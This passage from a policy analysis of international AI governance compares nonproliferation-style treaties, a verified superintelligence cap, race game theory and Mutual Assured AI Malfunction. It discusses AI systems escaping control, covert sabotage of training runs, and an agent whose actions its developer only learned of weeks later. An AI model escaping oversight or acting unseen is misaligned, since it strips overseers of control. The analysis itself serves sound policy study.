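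NPT+ looks weakest in relying on other countries to forgo the technology. Most governments could live without a bomb as long as their neighbours had none, but few would willingly give up a technology they wanted for hospitals and factories. Emery-Xu and colleagues think restricting the chips used for advanced AI may be impossible if ordinary economies also run on them. Companies in the leading countries would also want to sell them. After the Cold War, similar pressures helped to replace CoCom with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal agreement on exports of arms and related technology.

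NPT+ would also not address dangers that the leading powers created themselves. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each be sure of striking back after an attack, extra warheads added little, which made it easier to agree on cuts. The military benefit of better AI may not level off in this way. If every improvement brought a worthwhile advantage, the leading powers would keep taking risks to get it, however few other countries had the technology.

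### The objection to an unequal club

Hatz notes that a club of advanced states could deepen the division between strong and weak countries, a complaint that critics also make about the nuclear regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this and think it is probably unavoidable if only some countries are allowed to have the most advanced AI. They reply that the club could guarantee all other countries the economic benefits of AI. They also point out that the enormous cost of AI already makes small countries dependent on large ones, with or without a treaty.

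The strength of this reply depends on how reliable the guarantee is. Reactors supplied under Atoms for Peace stood on the recipient's own soil, whereas access to AI over the internet can be cut off overnight. America's allies learned this in June 2026, when an order from Washington led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models. O'Keefe reports that some people in poorer countries already feel the IAEA delivered fewer benefits than it promised, and he wants the recipients to lead in writing the terms.

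Good terms would probably have to include something the club could not take back. The leading powers could let other countries keep slightly older models on their own computers. They would give up little by doing so, because open models of similar quality are already available.

Partial denial could also make AI more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a country with little computing power and a serious enemy may cut corners on safety to keep up.

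### A promise about third parties

The United States and China could make a much narrower agreement than NPT+, to keep third parties from gaining a few dangerous abilities, such as designing a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that all nations have an interest in keeping such abilities from terrorists, and advanced chips from small pariah states.

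Their recommendations would make a reasonable list of duties for the two governments. Each would track advanced chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to these groups, protect model weights from theft, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use. This would make each government safer from attacks that the other's technology made possible, and neither would have to give up any AI of its own.

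Some violations would be easy to detect. If a Chinese company published a forbidden model, American researchers could download it and test it the same day. A secret transfer would be much harder to catch, since the weights of a large model fit on a portable drive. Each government would have to enforce the agreement mostly by pressuring its own companies and allies, as the superpowers did with their client states.

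This proposal is the closest to Article I of the NPT and fits the nuclear record best. The main doubt is whether both governments think the spread of AI makes them less safe. In the 1960s Moscow and Washington worried about even their own allies having the bomb. Today Chinese developers publish strong models for anyone to use, and Washington has decided not to ban American companies from doing the same. Neither government seems frightened enough yet to make such an agreement, though a serious attack could change that.

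The rival powers would also have to withhold powerful models from their own allies. The United States, for example, might have to deny a hacking model to an ally at war. That could be difficult, since it set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistani help. An agreement aimed only at terrorists would avoid this problem. Either agreement would delay the spread of most AI capabilities by months rather than decades, unless other developers caught up more slowly than they do now.

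### A verified limit on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants governments to stop superintelligence projects altogether because it expects that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, proposes that governments cap the computation used in training, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the cap harder to verify. The researchers believe this would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

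Al Ramiah and colleagues would build part of such a cap into the chips, for example by preventing them from working in very large groups. They would revise the cap as training methods improved, using tests that show when a new model has matched an older one with less computation. Negotiating all this could take a long time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators needed nine years of intermittent talks to reach the START treaty.

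Katzke and Futerman argue that a limit would serve both countries' national interests, even if neither government cared about humanity as a whole. They start from the belief among supporters of a race that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival that saw itself losing would then have good reason to attack before the project was finished.

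The leader could try to hide its project, but its data centres would be so large that this would be difficult. The rival might not attack if it still expected to win, but the race would then be too close for either side to risk slowing down for safety. And if the rival's spies could steal the work, the leader would no longer have a lead.

Winning would also be dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could use it to overthrow their own government.

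### Two games

Whether these dangers would stop a race depends on what a government expects to gain by racing alone. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, used earlier to judge how reliable inspections must be, with the case in which winning is worth 20.

| What the two governments do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 20 for the racer, 0 for the other |
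| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. A government that races gets 20 instead of 10 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

In the trust dilemma, a government should still race if its rival does. But if the rival holds back, the government gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Each government will therefore hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

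Katzke and Futerman's table gives the payoff of 2 to the government that holds back alone, which would make restraint the best choice in every case. This contradicts their text, so it looks like a slip.

The games differ only in the value of racing alone, which depends on how likely a government thinks it is that it would win safely. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 and winning safely is worth 40, but that an attack, a loss of control or a coup would leave the winner with 0. If a government puts its chance of winning safely at 50%, racing alone is worth 20 to it, more than mutual restraint, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers its estimate to 5%, racing alone is worth only 2, and it faces a trust dilemma. The game changes at 25%, where racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same.

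Restraint will hold without a threat of punishment only if both governments are pessimistic. If Washington were confident and Beijing were not, Washington would race, and Beijing, expecting this, would race too. Supporters of a limit therefore have to persuade the more confident government, which may well be the one in the lead.

Governments may also race because they fear a rival's project. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about survival will take the 10% risk. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same government would hold back. This is a good argument for verification, but it applies only if the government wants safety more than dominance, as Katzke and Futerman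 assume.

### Would great powers accept a limit on themselves?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The powers that banned biological weapons in the 1970s already had nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences that would not have changed the strategic balance at the time, and the United States withdrew from it once such defences began to look workable.

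Supporters of a limit could reply that superintelligence is more like a biological weapon than a missile. Biological weapons were unattractive partly because they might harm the side that used them. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have a similar reason to give it up. This is a fair reply, but that risk did not stop the Soviet Union from flagrantly violating the ban on biological weapons it had signed.

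Cheating could also do more damage than it did under earlier treaties. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that states usually keep agreements because their partners can retaliate later, but a single violation of an AI agreement might make retaliation impossible. Monitors would have to detect a violation while other states could still stop the project. At the speed assumed earlier, a government with 160,000 H100s could break a cap of 10^26 operations in 18 days, so a monthly inspection might come too late.

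The NPT let both rivals keep their nuclear weapons, but under this agreement both would have to do without superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would accept a cap most readily before either rival gained a large lead, because a clear leader would want a lot in return. They also worry that a cap would keep competitors close in capability, so several could race for the same breakthrough if the cap collapsed.

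For these reasons they reconsider the international monopoly that American officials proposed in 1946. One body would control the chips needed for the most advanced AI, and the United States and China might each hold a digital key, with both keys needed to start any large training run. Inspectors would then make fewer difficult judgements about how countries used their own machines. But whoever gained control of that body would have enormous power, and countries outside the leading group would have good reason to distrust it.

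Supporters of a limit disagree about how far governments should go to enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict may be enough once leaders understand the danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on that fear without requiring a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that tried to use AI to dominate its rivals would expect them to wreck its AI project. The rivals might first secretly corrupt a training run, then bomb the data centre if that failed. They would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

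Under MAIM, each country would rely on its spies to watch the others. Governments could make this more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, letting rivals see into their data centres, and building those centres far from cities. The benefit, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains, is that both sides slow down. But MAIM would not restrain ordinary military competition, and Hendrycks and colleagues encourage states to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

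The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The resemblance is weaker than the name suggests, because under MAIM a country can be threatened without having attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack.

A closer parallel is a preventive strike on a nuclear programme, but past cases give MAIM little support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed such strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but unlike the United States and China, neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

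Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were losing an AI race regularly attacked. Players don't put real cities at risk, so this is weak evidence that a president would do the same. Still, a government that expected to lose its independence might attack despite the risk.

It would also have to time the attack well. An early attack might hit a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model, while a late one would achieve little because the owner could already have copied the finished weights to other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting thresholds for escalation is a political problem with no purely technical solution.

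Secret sabotage is hard to tell from an accident. Training runs can fail because of faulty chips or software errors, so a developer might mistake a rival's attack for a bug and start again, in which case the attack would deter nobody. It might also wrongly suspect a rival when a run fails by accident. AI agents make this worse, because a developer may not learn for weeks what one of its agents has done, as OpenAI found with the Australian health portal. If such an agent damaged a Chinese training run, the Chinese government could reasonably suspect a deliberate attack.

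Barnett and Scher point out that under MAIM, developers must secure their projects well enough to keep out terrorists but leave them open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better protection for model weights, which could make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Opening data centres to view would help rivals judge a project but would not give them a safer way to stop it.

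### Companies own most of the technology

Each of these arrangements would require governments to control their companies. When American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the NPT, their governments controlled the bomb plants and could promise not to export what they made. AI companies, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, make money by distributing their products. A promise to keep AI from third parties would therefore mean little until Washington and Beijing passed laws binding their own developers.

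Private ownership of AI projects could make inspections easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would accept outside monitoring of companies more readily than of their own projects, and that an independent monitor would be more believable than a government vouching for its own firms. They doubt governments will leave AI to companies for much longer. If they are right, inspectors have a better chance of getting access now than they will once armed forces run the main projects.

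Company ownership makes sabotage more complicated, because Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in data centres abroad. To stop such training, Washington would have to attack a data centre in a third country or persuade that country's government to shut it down.
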